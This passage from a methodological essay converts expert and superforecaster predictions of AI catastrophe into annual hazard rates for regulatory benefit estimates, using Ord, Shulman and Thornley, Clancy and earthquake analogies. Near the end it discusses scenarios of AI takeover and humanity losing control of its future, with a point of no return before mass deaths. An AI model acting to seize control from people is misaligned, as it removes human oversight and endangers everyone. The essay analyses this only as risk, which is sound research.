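The LEAP question asked only whether at least one event would happen. An analyst who infers 0.79 expected events from the answer is also counting repeat events, on the added assumption that the rate stays the same after the first event. The rate might well fall, since some LEAP forecasters expected smaller disasters to bring protective mandates. If it halved after the first event, the expected number would be 0.67. The rate could also rise, for example if the first event exposed a flaw that many systems share and attackers could exploit. If it doubled, the expected number would be 1.03. Martin and Pindyck also assume a steady rate, and say they do so because it makes their model tractable.

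### Moving a forecast to the rule's start date

A forecast covers the years from the date of the survey, but a rule has benefits only from the date it takes effect. The analyst therefore has to rebase the forecast, which means converting it into a probability that starts when the rule starts. Let P₁ be the cumulative probability from the survey to the rule's start and P₂ the cumulative probability from the survey to the horizon. If no event has happened before the rule starts, the probability for the remaining years is:

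(P₂ − P₁) / (1 − P₁)

This works for any hazard curve, but a forecast for a single date gives only P₂. The constant-hazard assumption supplies P₁.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament provides an example of this correction. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, 169 forecasters took part between June and October. The AI experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent. Spread evenly over the roughly 78.2 years from the end of October 2022 to the end of 2100, that gives a hazard rate of 0.039 percent a year. At that rate, the chance over the 74 years remaining at the start of 2027 is 2.8 percent. An analyst who spread the full 3 percent over those 74 years without rebasing would overstate the hazard rate by about 6 percent.

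The same oversight causes a much larger error when the forecast has a short horizon. Suppose someone at the end of 2022 gave a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2030. By the start of 2027, four of the eight years will have passed without one, and the remaining probability will be 10.6 percent. If the analyst kept the 20 percent and spread it over the last four years, the hazard rate would double.

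Before rebasing, the analyst has to check that the event did not happen in the intervening years. This is trivial for extinction, but for an event with a threshold of 50 deaths it means comparing actual incidents with the wording of the question. If the event can recur and its rate is constant, the check does not affect the expected number of future events, because the rate is the same whether or not one has already happened.

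Some rules take effect years after an agency analyzes them, and a catastrophe could happen in the meantime. At an annual hazard rate of 0.0395, the chance that the first event comes between mid-2026 and the start of 2030 is 13 percent. An agency that counts only first events should reduce the benefits of a rule that starts in 2030 accordingly.

Rebasing removes the years that have passed but doesn't update the forecasters' opinions. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its participants might give quite different answers now. If a more recent forecast of the same event is available, using it is usually better than rebasing the old one.

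### Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit argument

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use the constant-hazard method to argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more US spending against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, even if future generations are given no weight. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

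They start with three of Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10 percent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 percent for one from engineered pandemics, and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. They assume that the risks are independent and multiply the chances of avoiding each one, 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, to get an 83 percent chance of avoiding all three. That leaves a 17 percent chance of at least one catastrophe in a century. If the chance is the same in every decade, it is 1.85 percent per decade, which compounds to 17 percent over ten decades.

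The 1.85 percent includes the risks of nuclear war and pandemics, so an agency that used it as the baseline for an AI rule would be crediting the rule with reducing those risks too. The AI risk alone is 10 percent over a century, which converts to 1.05 percent per decade.

Shulman and Thornley value a reduction in risk rather than multiplying the 1.85 percent by a loss. They estimate that a package of measures, including AI safety research, better laboratory security and nuclear diplomacy, would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. They value that reduction at $646 billion, using $7 million per statistical life and a 7 percent discount rate, and placing the whole benefit at the end of the decade. This figure counts only American lives.

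The 1.85 percent still matters because it makes the assumed reduction plausible. A cut of 0.1 points would remove about a twentieth of the decade's risk, and their preferred estimate of 0.5 points would remove a little over a quarter. If the coming decade carried only a tenth as much risk as the even spread implies, or 0.185 percent, the package would have to remove more than half of the risk to achieve a cut of 0.1 points, and a cut of 0.5 points would be impossible.

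In a footnote, Shulman and Thornley give reasons to doubt that this decade is as dangerous as later ones. The critical period for AI and pandemics may be more than ten years off, and most of the nuclear risk may depend on future technology that threatens a country's ability to retaliate. They think better preparation in later decades at least partly offsets this, but they do not quantify either effect.

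The doubt about spreading AI risk evenly is more serious than a footnote suggests. Ord's 10 percent is the product of a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if it arrives. The risk depends on a technology that did not exist when he made the estimate, yet an even spread assigns as much risk to the decades before its arrival as to those after. Shulman and Thornley's decade also starts in 2025, five years after Ord published his estimate. This shift would matter if the hazard rose or fell over time, but it makes no difference under a constant hazard because every decade has the same risk.

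### Why a constant rate suits some earthquakes

The method has a much longer record in earthquake engineering. The US Geological Survey (USGS), which maps earthquake hazards for building codes, often describes a level of ground shaking by its chance of being exceeded in 50 years. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About Return Periods* converts a 10 percent chance in 50 years into a return period, the average time between occurrences, by dividing 50 by −ln(0.9). This gives 474.6 years, so engineers call it "475-year" shaking. The same calculation gives the AI catastrophe in the running example a return period of 1,443 years.

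A companion page, *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About Annual Probability of Exceedance*, warns against scaling up by simple multiplication. Shaking with a 10 percent chance in 50 years has a 65 percent chance in 500 years by the exact formula, not 100 percent, and the page's rule of thumb gives 69 percent. The page also notes that an event with a 95 percent chance of happening within a certain period should happen about three times per period on average, so a historical record that shows nothing like that frequency is a reason to doubt a claim of 95 percent.

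Seismologists can apply such tests because they have long records of a process that changes slowly. Ellsworth, Llenos and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing seismicity in the U.S. midcontinent*, compared two equal-sized areas of the central and eastern United States. In the eastern area, the earthquake rate stayed much the same from 1930 to 2014, so they concluded that a constant-rate model should have predictive power there for the next 50 years, the period that matters for building codes.

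The western area, which includes Oklahoma, also had a steady rate for most of the twentieth century, apart from a cluster near Denver in the 1960s caused by fluid injection at a deep well. In 2009 the rate rose sharply because oil and gas companies were pumping wastewater underground, and the added pressure was setting off faults. USGS (2016) counted an average of 24 earthquakes a year of magnitude 3 or more in the central United States from 1973 to 2008, and 1,010 in 2015. A forecaster who extended the old rate would have underestimated the 2015 count by a factor of about 40. The rate later fell as companies injected less fluid in parts of Oklahoma and Kansas, according to the agency's *2018 one‐year seismic hazard forecast for the central and eastern United States* (2018).

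USGS responded by issuing one-year forecasts for these areas, explaining that human-induced earthquakes depend on commercial and policy decisions that can change rapidly. It kept the 50-year maps for natural earthquakes, since a building lasts roughly that long.

Even for natural earthquakes, a constant rate is an approximation. Strain builds up along a fault and an earthquake releases it, so the danger may depend on how long ago the last one struck. *Time-Dependent Earthquake Probability Maps* describes models that account for this, so they need the date of the last earthquake as well as the average interval between earthquakes.

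### Whether anything keeps the AI hazard steady

AI looks much more like the western area. Companies decide how capable to make their systems and how widely to release them, and governments decide what to allow. Both can change course within months. LEAP's experts also think the hazard depends heavily on what AI can do, since their median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is five times as high with rapid progress to 2030 as with slow progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence by 2050. If the hazard depends on capability, and capability changes greatly by 2100, the hazard would stay constant only if some other change, such as better safeguards, offset the effect almost exactly.

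The historical record can't settle whether the annual rate is right, let alone whether it is constant. At 0.069 percent a year, the chance of a full century without a catastrophe would be 93 percent, so a few years without one provide almost no evidence either way.

The best evidence for a steady rate is the LEAP forecasters' conditional dates for the smaller AI-driven event, 25 percent by 2031 and 50 percent by 2035. If the condition is an event by the end of 2050, a constant hazard rate of 0.0395 would reach those percentages in autumn 2030 and late 2035, close to the forecasters' dates. A steady rate is also more plausible for this event because forecasters most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and neither requires a new kind of AI.

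But the same panel expected one of these dangers to grow. Even with slow AI progress, its median forecast for cybercrime losses reported to the FBI rises from $25 billion in 2026 to $46 billion in 2031. Rising losses need not mean a rising chance of disaster, since better defenses could keep that chance steady while ordinary fraud increases. Still, the close fit shows only that a constant rate fairly summarizes what these forecasters expect. It does not identify anything that would keep the rate constant, as slow geological change does in the eastern United States.

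An agency has no comparable reason to assume a constant hazard for the catastrophe in the running example. The resulting 1.4 percent for 2027 to 2046 could be too high if most of the danger comes from systems that nobody builds until the second half of the century. It could be too low if those systems arrive in the next few years and humanity either suffers the catastrophe soon afterward or learns to prevent it.

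## Fitting a curve to forecasts for several dates

When the same people answer for several dates, the differences between their answers show how much risk they expect from one date to the next, and the analyst can use a separate rate for each interval.

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gave probabilities for the end of 2030, 2050 and 2100. They first forecast alone, then debated with fellow superforecasters or fellow experts, and then in mixed teams. They could revise their answers until October 31. Williams, who wrote up some of the results, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar reverses the two numbers, which can't be right because 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions.

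### From three probabilities to three rates

If P₁ is the cumulative probability by one date and P₂ the cumulative probability by a later one, the average hazard rate between them is the increase in cumulative hazard divided by the number of years:

h = [ln(1 − P₁) − ln(1 − P₂)] / (t₂ − t₁)

The AI experts' median probabilities that AI would cause human extinction were 0.02 percent by 2030, 1.1 percent by 2050 and 3 percent by 2100. The question's definition of extinction included a fall in population below 5,000. The cumulative hazards for these dates are 0.00020, 0.01106 and 0.03046. The cumulative hazard grows by 0.01086 between the end of 2030 and the end of 2050, and dividing by twenty years gives a rate of 0.054 percent a year.

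The table shows the same calculation for the superforecasters and for a second question about AI killing more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The first interval starts at the end of October 2022, so it lasts 8.2 years.

| Who answered, and event | Medians for 2030; 2050; 2100 | Annual rate to end of 2030 | Annual rate, 2031–2050 | Annual rate, 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, extinction | 0.02%; 1.1%; 3% | 0.0024% | 0.054% | 0.039% |
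| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.0001%; 0.03%; 0.38% | 0.00001% | 0.0015% | 0.0070% |
| Experts, over 10% killed | 0.35%; 5%; 12% | 0.043% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| Superforecasters, over 10% killed | 0.01%; 0.73%; 2.13% | 0.0012% | 0.036% | 0.028% |

For extinction, the two groups' curves differ in shape as well as height. The experts' rate is highest between 2031 and 2050 and then falls by more than a quarter. The superforecasters' rate is nearly five times as high after 2050 as in the twenty years before.

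For the smaller catastrophe, both groups' rates fall after 2050. The superforecasters' extinction rate is about 4 percent of their catastrophe rate in 2031–2050 and 25 percent afterward, while the experts' proportion stays near 25 percent throughout. The superforecasters may have thought that AI able to kill everyone would come much later than AI able to kill a tenth of humanity. Some teams argued that killing everyone would be very hard to organize because millions of people live in remote places. An analyst who applies one event's curve to another could get the wrong shape, even if the same people forecast both events.

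### Comparing the result with a constant rate

The analysis period of 2027 to 2046 includes four years at the first rate and sixteen at the second. For the experts' extinction forecast, that gives a cumulative hazard of 0.0088 and a period probability of 0.87 percent. A constant rate fitted to the 3 percent alone gives 0.78 percent. The two results are close partly by luck, because the constant rate is much too high up to 2030 and too low for the next sixteen years, and these errors mostly cancel.

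They do not cancel for the superforecasters, whose interval rates give a period probability of 0.024 percent. A constant rate fitted to their 0.38 percent forecast gives 0.097 percent, about four times as much.

An agency with a single forecast for 2100 could scale one of these curves to match it. In the running example, the 5 percent forecast corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.0513 from 2027 to 2100. In the experts' extinction curve, 29 percent of the hazard for those years falls before the end of 2046, compared with 6 percent in the superforecasters' curve. The probability for 2027 to 2046 is therefore 1.5 percent with the experts' shape, 0.3 percent with the superforecasters', and 1.4 percent at a constant rate.

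Ignoring when deaths occur within a forecast period can make reducing risk over a longer period appear less valuable than reducing it over a shorter one. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* uses the superforecasters' figures to estimate what a 1 percent cut in the risk of an AI catastrophe would be worth to the US government, at $7 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate. The estimate is $8.4 billion for the risk through 2050 but only $5.9 billion for the risk through 2100, even though the longer period includes the shorter one. The calculation places all the deaths at the end of each period, so extending the period discounts the early deaths more heavily. This makes the figures too low, as stated in the post. Spreading the same deaths over the intervals in the table gives roughly $11 billion through 2050 and $20 billion through 2100.

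The post also divides the 2050 figure by 28 to get a benefit of about $300 million a year. This average is a harmless way to express the total, but it would be a poor estimate for any particular year in a regulatory analysis, because the superforecasters put less than 2 percent of the risk through 2050 in the years before 2031.

### Why the 2022 levels are out of date

These forecasts illustrate the method, but an agency shouldn't use their probabilities today. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares participants' short-range answers with what happened on 38 questions. Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress. Across four AI benchmarks, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6 percent to the results that AI systems achieved, and the superforecasters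 9.7 percent. The superforecasters had also given a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July 2025.

The results are only a weak reason to prefer the experts' hazard curve or the other group's. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-range risk. The results are still a good reason to ask both groups again.

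The institute's 2026 LEAP medians for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity cover the same three dates. With slow progress, they imply hazard rates of 0.018 percent a year to the end of 2030, 0.046 percent from 2031 to 2050 and 0.020 percent after that. With rapid progress, the rates are 0.22, 0.21 and 0.11 percent, so the hazard rate is already at its highest when the analysis period begins.

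Over 2027 to 2046, these rates give a period probability of 0.8 percent with slow progress and 4.1 percent with rapid progress. Constant rates fitted to the 2100 answers would give 0.5 and 2.8 percent, about a third too low. Applying either shape to the running example would raise its period probability from 1.4 to about 2.0 percent. The 2022 experts also put more of the risk of the same kind of event before 2050 than a constant rate would, but by a smaller margin. Because the panels and the conditions differ, the smaller margin does not establish that experts now expect the danger sooner.

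### Clancy's conversion for engineered pandemics

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) makes a more elaborate conversion of XPT forecasts about biology. He asks whether speeding up science does more good than harm if it also lets small groups build dangerous viruses sooner. To answer, he needs to know the current annual risk of an engineered pandemic, when that risk will jump, and by how much.

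He starts from the median forecasts of the probability that an engineered pathogen will kill more than 1 percent of humanity within a five-year period. The superforecasters' medians were 0.25 percent by 2030, 1.5 percent by 2050 and 4 percent by 2100. The medians for the experts on biological risk, of whom there were only 14, were 1.22, 8 and 10.25 percent for the same dates.

The interval method converts the experts' forecasts to annual rates of 0.18 percent up to 2030, 0.35 percent from then to 2050, and 0.05 percent afterward. The superforecasters' rates for the same periods are 0.04, 0.06 and 0.05 percent. Clancy counts seven years in the first interval, but the question ran to the end of 2030, so eight would be closer and would lower the experts' first rate to 0.15 percent.

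For comparison, he makes the same calculation for natural pandemics. The experts' rate for natural pandemics rises by half after 2030, while their rate for engineered pandemics nearly doubles. The superforecasters' rate for natural pandemics falls slightly. He would expect this pattern if forecasters think new technology will add to the danger, but he calls the evidence weak because most of the changes are much smaller than the uncertainty in the medians.

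### Allowing for competing events

A competing event is one that prevents the forecast event or changes the world so much that the question no longer applies. Someone may give a low probability of an engineered pandemic by 2100 because they think engineered viruses are hard to make, or because they think the viruses are easy to make but AI will have transformed the world long before anyone releases one. These two views imply very different hazard rates for a world that stays much as it is.

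Clancy wants the rate for that unchanged world, so he estimates how likely each group thought it was to last. He counts two events that would end it: human extinction from a non-biological cause, and transformative AI, for which he uses the forecast that world economic output will grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100. The experts' probabilities are 5.1 and 25 percent, which total 30.1 percent. The superforecasters' total is 3.65 percent. Assuming a constant annual probability over 77 years, the experts' total implies a 0.46 percent chance each year that the unchanged world ends.

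He then divides each pandemic forecast by the chance that the world has not changed by that date:

P(pandemic, if the world has not changed) = P(pandemic) / P(world has not changed)

For the experts, the chance that the world is still unchanged in 2050 is about 88 percent, so their 8 percent forecast becomes 9.06 percent. Their forecast for 2100 rises from 10.25 to 14.62 percent. The superforecasters' figures barely change.

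The division overcorrects for later dates. Before the adjustment, the experts' forecasts rise by 2.25 percentage points between 2050 and 2100. The chance that the world has not changed stays above 70 percent throughout, so a correct adjustment could make that rise at most 3.2 points. Clancy's adjusted forecasts rise by 5.6 points. The formula assumes that no pandemic happens if the world changes before the end date, but a pandemic in 2035 would count in the forecast even if transformative AI arrived in 2070.

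An analyst can avoid the problem by adjusting the probability added in each interval for the chance of a change before or during it. For the experts' forecasts, this gives a rate of about 0.06 percent a year after 2050, instead of the 0.13 percent in his paper. The rate he relies on, for 2030 to 2050, falls only from 0.41 to 0.39 percent.

A regulatory analysis of AI risk should usually leave this adjustment out. An agency's estimate of benefits takes into account the chance that something else happens first, and an ordinary forecast already includes that chance. Clancy needs the adjustment because his model separately discounts future benefits for the chance that the world changes, so using the raw forecasts would count that chance twice. Transformative AI also can't be treated as a competing event in an analysis of AI catastrophe, since it is the most likely cause of one.

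Another catastrophe could cause extinction before AI does, but this has little effect on the XPT's extinction figures. The experts' median forecast for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 6 percent. If AI accounts for 3 percentage points of that, the chance of extinction from something else is about 3.1 percent. Even dividing the AI forecast by the full chance of avoiding extinction from other causes through 2100 would raise it only from 3 to 3.1 percent.

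### Choosing when the risk jumps

Clancy next assumes that the annual probability of a pandemic stays at a baseline level, q₀, until some year s, and then jumps to a higher level, q₁. The adjusted forecast for 2030 gives the baseline, which is 0.18 percent for the experts. The forecast for 2050 then has to satisfy:

(1 − q₀)^(s − 2023) × (1 − q₁)^(2050 − s) = 1 − P(2050)

This is one equation with two unknowns, s and q₁. A later jump leaves fewer years before 2050, so the new level has to be higher. With the experts' 9.06 percent, the new level is 0.41 percent a year for a jump in 2030, 0.64 percent for 2040, and 1.1 percent for 2045.

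No one asked the forecasters when the risk would jump, so he had to choose a year. He wanted a high annual probability, to avoid understating the dangers of science, but not one that depended heavily on the exact year or required a sudden, short spike. He chose 2037 for the experts and 2038 for the superforecasters. For the superforecasters, the annual probability doubles from 0.04 to 0.08 percent. For the experts, his text gives a new level of 0.53 percent, but his table of preferred rates gives 0.58 percent. The formula gives 0.53 percent with a jump in 2037, and 0.58 percent would require a jump between 2038 and 2039.

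He also uses the higher figure to estimate expected deaths, assuming that pandemics killing between 1 and 10 percent of humanity kill 2 percent on average, and that larger ones short of extinction kill 20 percent. Under the experts' forecasts, an individual's annual chance of dying in an engineered pandemic rises from 0.0075 to 0.046 percent. About half of that 0.046 percent comes from extinction, which he estimates from a separate question, so using 0.53 instead of 0.58 would lower the total by only about 5 percent.

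His choice of year affects the peak more than the twenty-year total. Over 2027 to 2046, the experts' probability of a pandemic is about 7 percent whether the jump comes in 2030 or 2037, and would be closer to 5 percent if it came in 2045. His reason for leaning toward a high peak also doesn't apply to an agency. A high estimate of the danger is cautious when the question is whether to speed up science, but it makes a safety rule look more valuable.

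A single jump in the annual probability does not fit the most pessimistic forecasts. Clancy estimated the experts' 90th-percentile answers from charts as 5 percent by 2030, 10 percent by 2050 and 25 percent by 2100. After his adjustment, these imply an annual probability that falls from 0.75 percent up to 2030 to 0.34 percent between 2030 and 2050, then rises to 0.64 percent after 2050. He suggests that this group may think the dangerous period has already begun, which would explain the high early rate but not the later rise. Part of the rise comes from his adjustment, since the unadjusted rates are 0.73, 0.27 and 0.36 percent. The rest may arise because forecasters prefer round numbers, or because the 90th-percentile answer can come from different people for different dates.

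### How much three dates leave open

An average rate for 2031 to 2050 does not show how the risk is spread over those twenty years. The following two curves both match the XPT experts' extinction forecasts for all three dates.

| Years | Early curve, annual rate | Late curve, annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 0.0024% | 0.0024% |
| 2031–2040 | 0.106% | 0.0024% |
| 2041–2050 | 0.0024% | 0.106% |
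| 2051–2100 | 0.039% | 0.039% |
| Period probability, 2027–2046 | 1.08% | 0.67% |

In the early curve, dangerous systems might arrive around 2031, with defenses catching up by 2041. In the late curve, the systems arrive in 2041. A rule that removes a tenth of the hazard, applied to the hypothetical $10 trillion loss, has benefits of $8.2 billion under the early curve and $4.1 billion under the late curve at a 3 percent discount rate. At 7 percent, they are $5.8 billion and $2.2 billion. Discounting reduces the late curve's benefits by a larger proportion because most of its risk comes at the end of the period.

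More extreme curves are possible. The analysis period ends between two of the survey's dates, so the forecasts establish only that the experts' cumulative probability by the end of 2046 is between 0.02 and 1.1 percent. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about AI. For example, if the hazard never falls before 2050, the period probability can't be much above 0.9 percent.

Another option is to fit a smooth curve to two of the dates and test it against the third. Engineers often model machine failures with a Weibull curve, in which cumulative hazard is proportional to a power of elapsed time. The curve has two parameters, so the forecasts for 2050 and 2100 determine it. Fitted to the XPT experts' extinction forecasts, it gives a 0.32 percent chance by 2030, sixteen times their actual forecast. For the superforecasters, it gives about 0.0014 percent, fourteen times theirs. Both groups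 thought the first eight years were much safer than the curve suggests.

But the Weibull curve does better over the analysis period, which includes only four of those early years. For the experts, it gives a period probability of 0.78 percent, compared with 0.87 percent from the interval rates. For the superforecasters, it gives 0.020 percent, compared with 0.024 percent. An analyst with no view on when the danger arrives could reasonably use either method, as long as the agency also reports results for an early and a late curve.

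### Checking the answers before fitting

A cumulative probability can't fall as the horizon gets longer. If the forecasts fall, the formula gives an impossible negative hazard rate. Individual forecasters sometimes make this error, as one XPT participant complained, and an analyst can also create it by mixing surveys. For example, the XPT experts gave a 5 percent chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050, and LEAP's experts gave 2 percent by 2100 if progress is slow. Combining the two would produce a rate of about −0.06 percent a year for the second half of the century.

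A second check applies when one event includes another. For example, the hazard rate for extinction should not exceed the rate for a catastrophe that kills a tenth or more of humanity, at least if extinction would take less than five years. The XPT medians pass both checks in every interval.

Passing them does not make the medians one person's view. Suppose three forecasters give these answers:

| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Points added, 2031–2050 | Points added, 2051–2100 |
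|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 2% | 30% | 1 | 28 |
| B | 0% | 10% | 12% | 10 | 2 |
| C | 3% | 4% | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| Median of the column | 1% | 4% | 12% | 1 | 2 |

The medians for the three dates, 1, 4 and 12 percent, come from three different people, and nobody in the group forecast all three values. A curve fitted to these medians adds 3 percentage points of risk in the middle interval and 8 in the last, but the median forecaster added only 1 and 2.

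The XPT medians could well have this problem. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that participants strongly concerned about AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. The medians for 2030 and 2100 may therefore come from people with quite different views of AI.

It is somewhat reassuring that the shape holds within a smaller group. For long-range questions, the tournament's organizers rewarded participants for predicting what others would say. The five AI experts who did this best had median extinction forecasts of 0.0003, 0.08 and 0.24 percent. Their hazard rate for 2031 to 2050 is less than a tenth of the full expert group's, but it too is highest in those years and falls somewhat after 2050. Five people are too few for this to be conclusive. An agency that can get the individual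 answers should calculate interval rates for each forecaster before combining them.

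## Deriving the curve from forecasts of when advanced AI arrives

An early and a late hazard curve can match the same forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100. They differ in when dangerous systems appear, a date many people have forecast directly. If most of the danger begins when AI reaches some capability level, such as doing any office job better than a person, an analyst can build the curve from a forecast of when AI will reach that level and an estimate of the hazard afterward.

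### The arrival formula

Let f(a) be the chance that AI reaches the stated capability level in year a. Let R be the post-arrival risk, which is the chance that arrival leads to a catastrophe at any later time. Let G(k) be the share of that risk that takes effect within k years of arrival, so that G describes the lag. The chance of a catastrophe by the end of year t is then:

P(t) = Σ f(a) × R × G(t − a), summed over arrival years a up to t

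Suppose advanced AI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in 2030 and a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2035, and that the post-arrival risk is 6 percent, half of which takes effect at once and half five years later. By the end of 2035, the full 6 percent applies to an arrival in 2030, which contributes 0.6 percent (10 percent of 6 percent). Only half applies to an arrival in 2035, which also contributes 0.6 percent (20 percent of 3 percent), for a total of 1.2 percent.

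The benefit formula needs the chance in each year given no catastrophe so far, which is:

qₜ = [P(t) − P(t−1)] / [1 − P(t−1)]

The simplest case is Toby Ord's 10 percent estimate, which multiplies a 50 percent chance that advanced AI arrives within a century by a 20 percent risk of catastrophe if it does. He based the 50 percent on what he saw as the expert community's view. Ord treats the century as one interval, so his estimate gives the total risk but not how it is spread across years. Dividing it by year requires a timeline, meaning a probability of arrival for each year.

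### The running example with LEAP's timeline

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about AGI in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median forecasts were a 25 percent chance of arrival by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065.

Dividing the running example's 5 percent by 80 percent gives a post-arrival risk of 6.25 percent. The table assumes no lag and an even spread of arrivals within each interval.

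| Arrival years | Share of the century's arrivals | Chance of catastrophe in each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2039 | 25% | 0.096% |
| 2040–2050 | 25% | 0.114% |
| 2051–2065 | 25% | 0.083% |
| 2066–2099 | 25% | 0.037% |

Thirteen years at 0.096 percent and seven at 0.114 percent give a period probability of 2.0 percent, compared with 1.4 percent at a constant rate. Spreading arrivals evenly within each interval affects this result only for 2040–2050, because the analysis period ends partway through that interval. The period probability would be 2.5 percent if all the arrivals in that interval came before the end of 2046, and 1.25 percent if they all came later.

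On a faster timeline, with 90 percent of the century's probability of arrival falling before 2047, the period probability is 4.5 percent. The century total is still 5 percent, and only the arrival dates change.

### How long the danger takes to follow

The no-lag assumption fits McAleese's view of the danger. He expects the risk to rise steeply when someone builds a superintelligence, an AI much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, and then to stop growing. By then, either the catastrophe has happened or a superintelligence with beneficial goals can prevent later ones. But AGI as LEAP defines it is not superintelligence, and a catastrophe might come years after AGI arrives.

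Suppose that any catastrophe comes exactly ten years after arrival. Only arrivals by the end of 2036 can then cause one within the analysis period, and LEAP's timeline puts just 19 percent of the century's arrivals that early. The period probability falls from 2.0 to 1.0 percent. (Arrivals after 2090 would now cause catastrophes after 2100, so the post-arrival risk has to rise from 6.25 to 6.7 percent to keep the century total at 5 percent.)

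The danger might instead persist, with the same hazard every year once AGI arrives. A century total of 5 percent then implies a hazard of about 0.14 percent a year. If AGI arrived at the start of 2040, only seven of the 61 years of danger through the end of 2100 would fall within the analysis period.

| When the danger comes | Period probability, LEAP timeline | Period probability, fast timeline |
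|---|---|---|
| In the year of arrival | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Ten years after arrival | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| At an equal rate in every year after arrival | 0.4% | 0.8% |

For the fast timeline, the last two rows assume that the 90 percent is spread evenly over 2027 to 2046 and the remaining 10 percent evenly over the rest of the century. If all of the 90 percent were assigned to the years through 2036 instead, a ten-year lag would make almost no difference.

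There is little evidence on how long the lag is. McAleese cites a 2014 survey in which experts gave a 10 percent chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years and a 75 percent chance within thirty. If the catastrophe comes with superintelligence, and superintelligence never comes if it hasn't followed human-level AI within thirty years, LEAP's timeline gives a period probability of about 0.8 percent.

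Some forecasters now expect a much shorter lag. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects superintelligence to follow quickly once AI can take over AI research, because that AI can build its successors. He quotes the forecaster Eli Lifland, who is very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months.

However, losing control and mass death are separate events. thezvi distinguishes between AI gaining some capability, the point of no return after which human decisions no longer matter, a visible takeover, and everyone's death. Years could separate these events. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt puts the chance of human extinction within 300 years of an AI takeover at around 25 percent.

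The agency should count catastrophes whose point of no return falls within the analysis period, even if the deaths come later, because a rule can prevent a catastrophe only while people are still in control. If control is lost in 2040 and the deaths come in 2050, the agency should credit a rule that would have kept people in control in 2040 with the lives saved in 2050. The Department of Energy does something similar when it follows appliances until they wear out. The agency should still discount each loss from the year it occurs. If the point of no return comes at arrival and the deaths ten years later, the relevant probability on LEAP's timeline is 2.0 percent rather than 1.0 percent, and the losses are discounted for ten more years.

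### Current timelines and their definitions

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026) gives some of the earliest dates of any group for the arrival of advanced AI. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. The table compares these dates with forecasts from LEAP, AI Impacts and attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security.

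| Who answered, and when | What counts as arrival | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | A commercial AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters, same survey | Same | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2047 |
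| AI Impacts, December 2024, as given by Portfolio | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than humans | 50% by 2042 |
| Same | Every occupation can be automated | 50% by 2098 |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | AI can fully automate over 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than humans | Medians: 25% by 2030, 50% by 2033 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows progress |
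| Same | AI researchers good enough that a company would rather rely on them alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, on the same condition |

LEAP's date of 2050 is not directly comparable with the other dates because it assumes that AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, the chance reaches 50 percent around 2058. LEAP's forecast is also for when more than half of its panelists would agree that AGI exists, which could be a year or two after AGI arrives. If a catastrophe immediately followed arrival, the panel might be unable to vote.

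The definition of advanced AI can change the answer a great deal. In the AI Impacts survey, the forecast dates for AI doing every task and for automating every occupation are 56 years apart, and according to Portfolio, the researchers are unsure why the gap is so large. If AI has a 50 percent chance of doing every task by 2042, at least half of the probability of arrival this century falls before 2047, and the running example's period probability is at least 2.5 percent. Respondents to the 2023 round gave a 10 percent chance that every occupation could be automated by 2037 and a 50 percent chance by 2116. Interpolating between those dates gives a period probability of about 1.7 percent.

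The summit attendees' median date for AGI is 17 years earlier than that of LEAP's experts. This gap more likely reflects who answered than how AGI was defined, since people who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on its risks. The summit's definition includes physical jobs, which LEAP's leaves out, and several attendees said that this made their dates later.

The age of a forecast also matters. In August 2022, McAleese recorded a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2041 on the forecasting site Metaculus, but that forecast is too old to compare with the figures above. AI Impacts' date for machines that can do every task moved from 2059 in its 2022 survey to 2042 in its 2024 survey.

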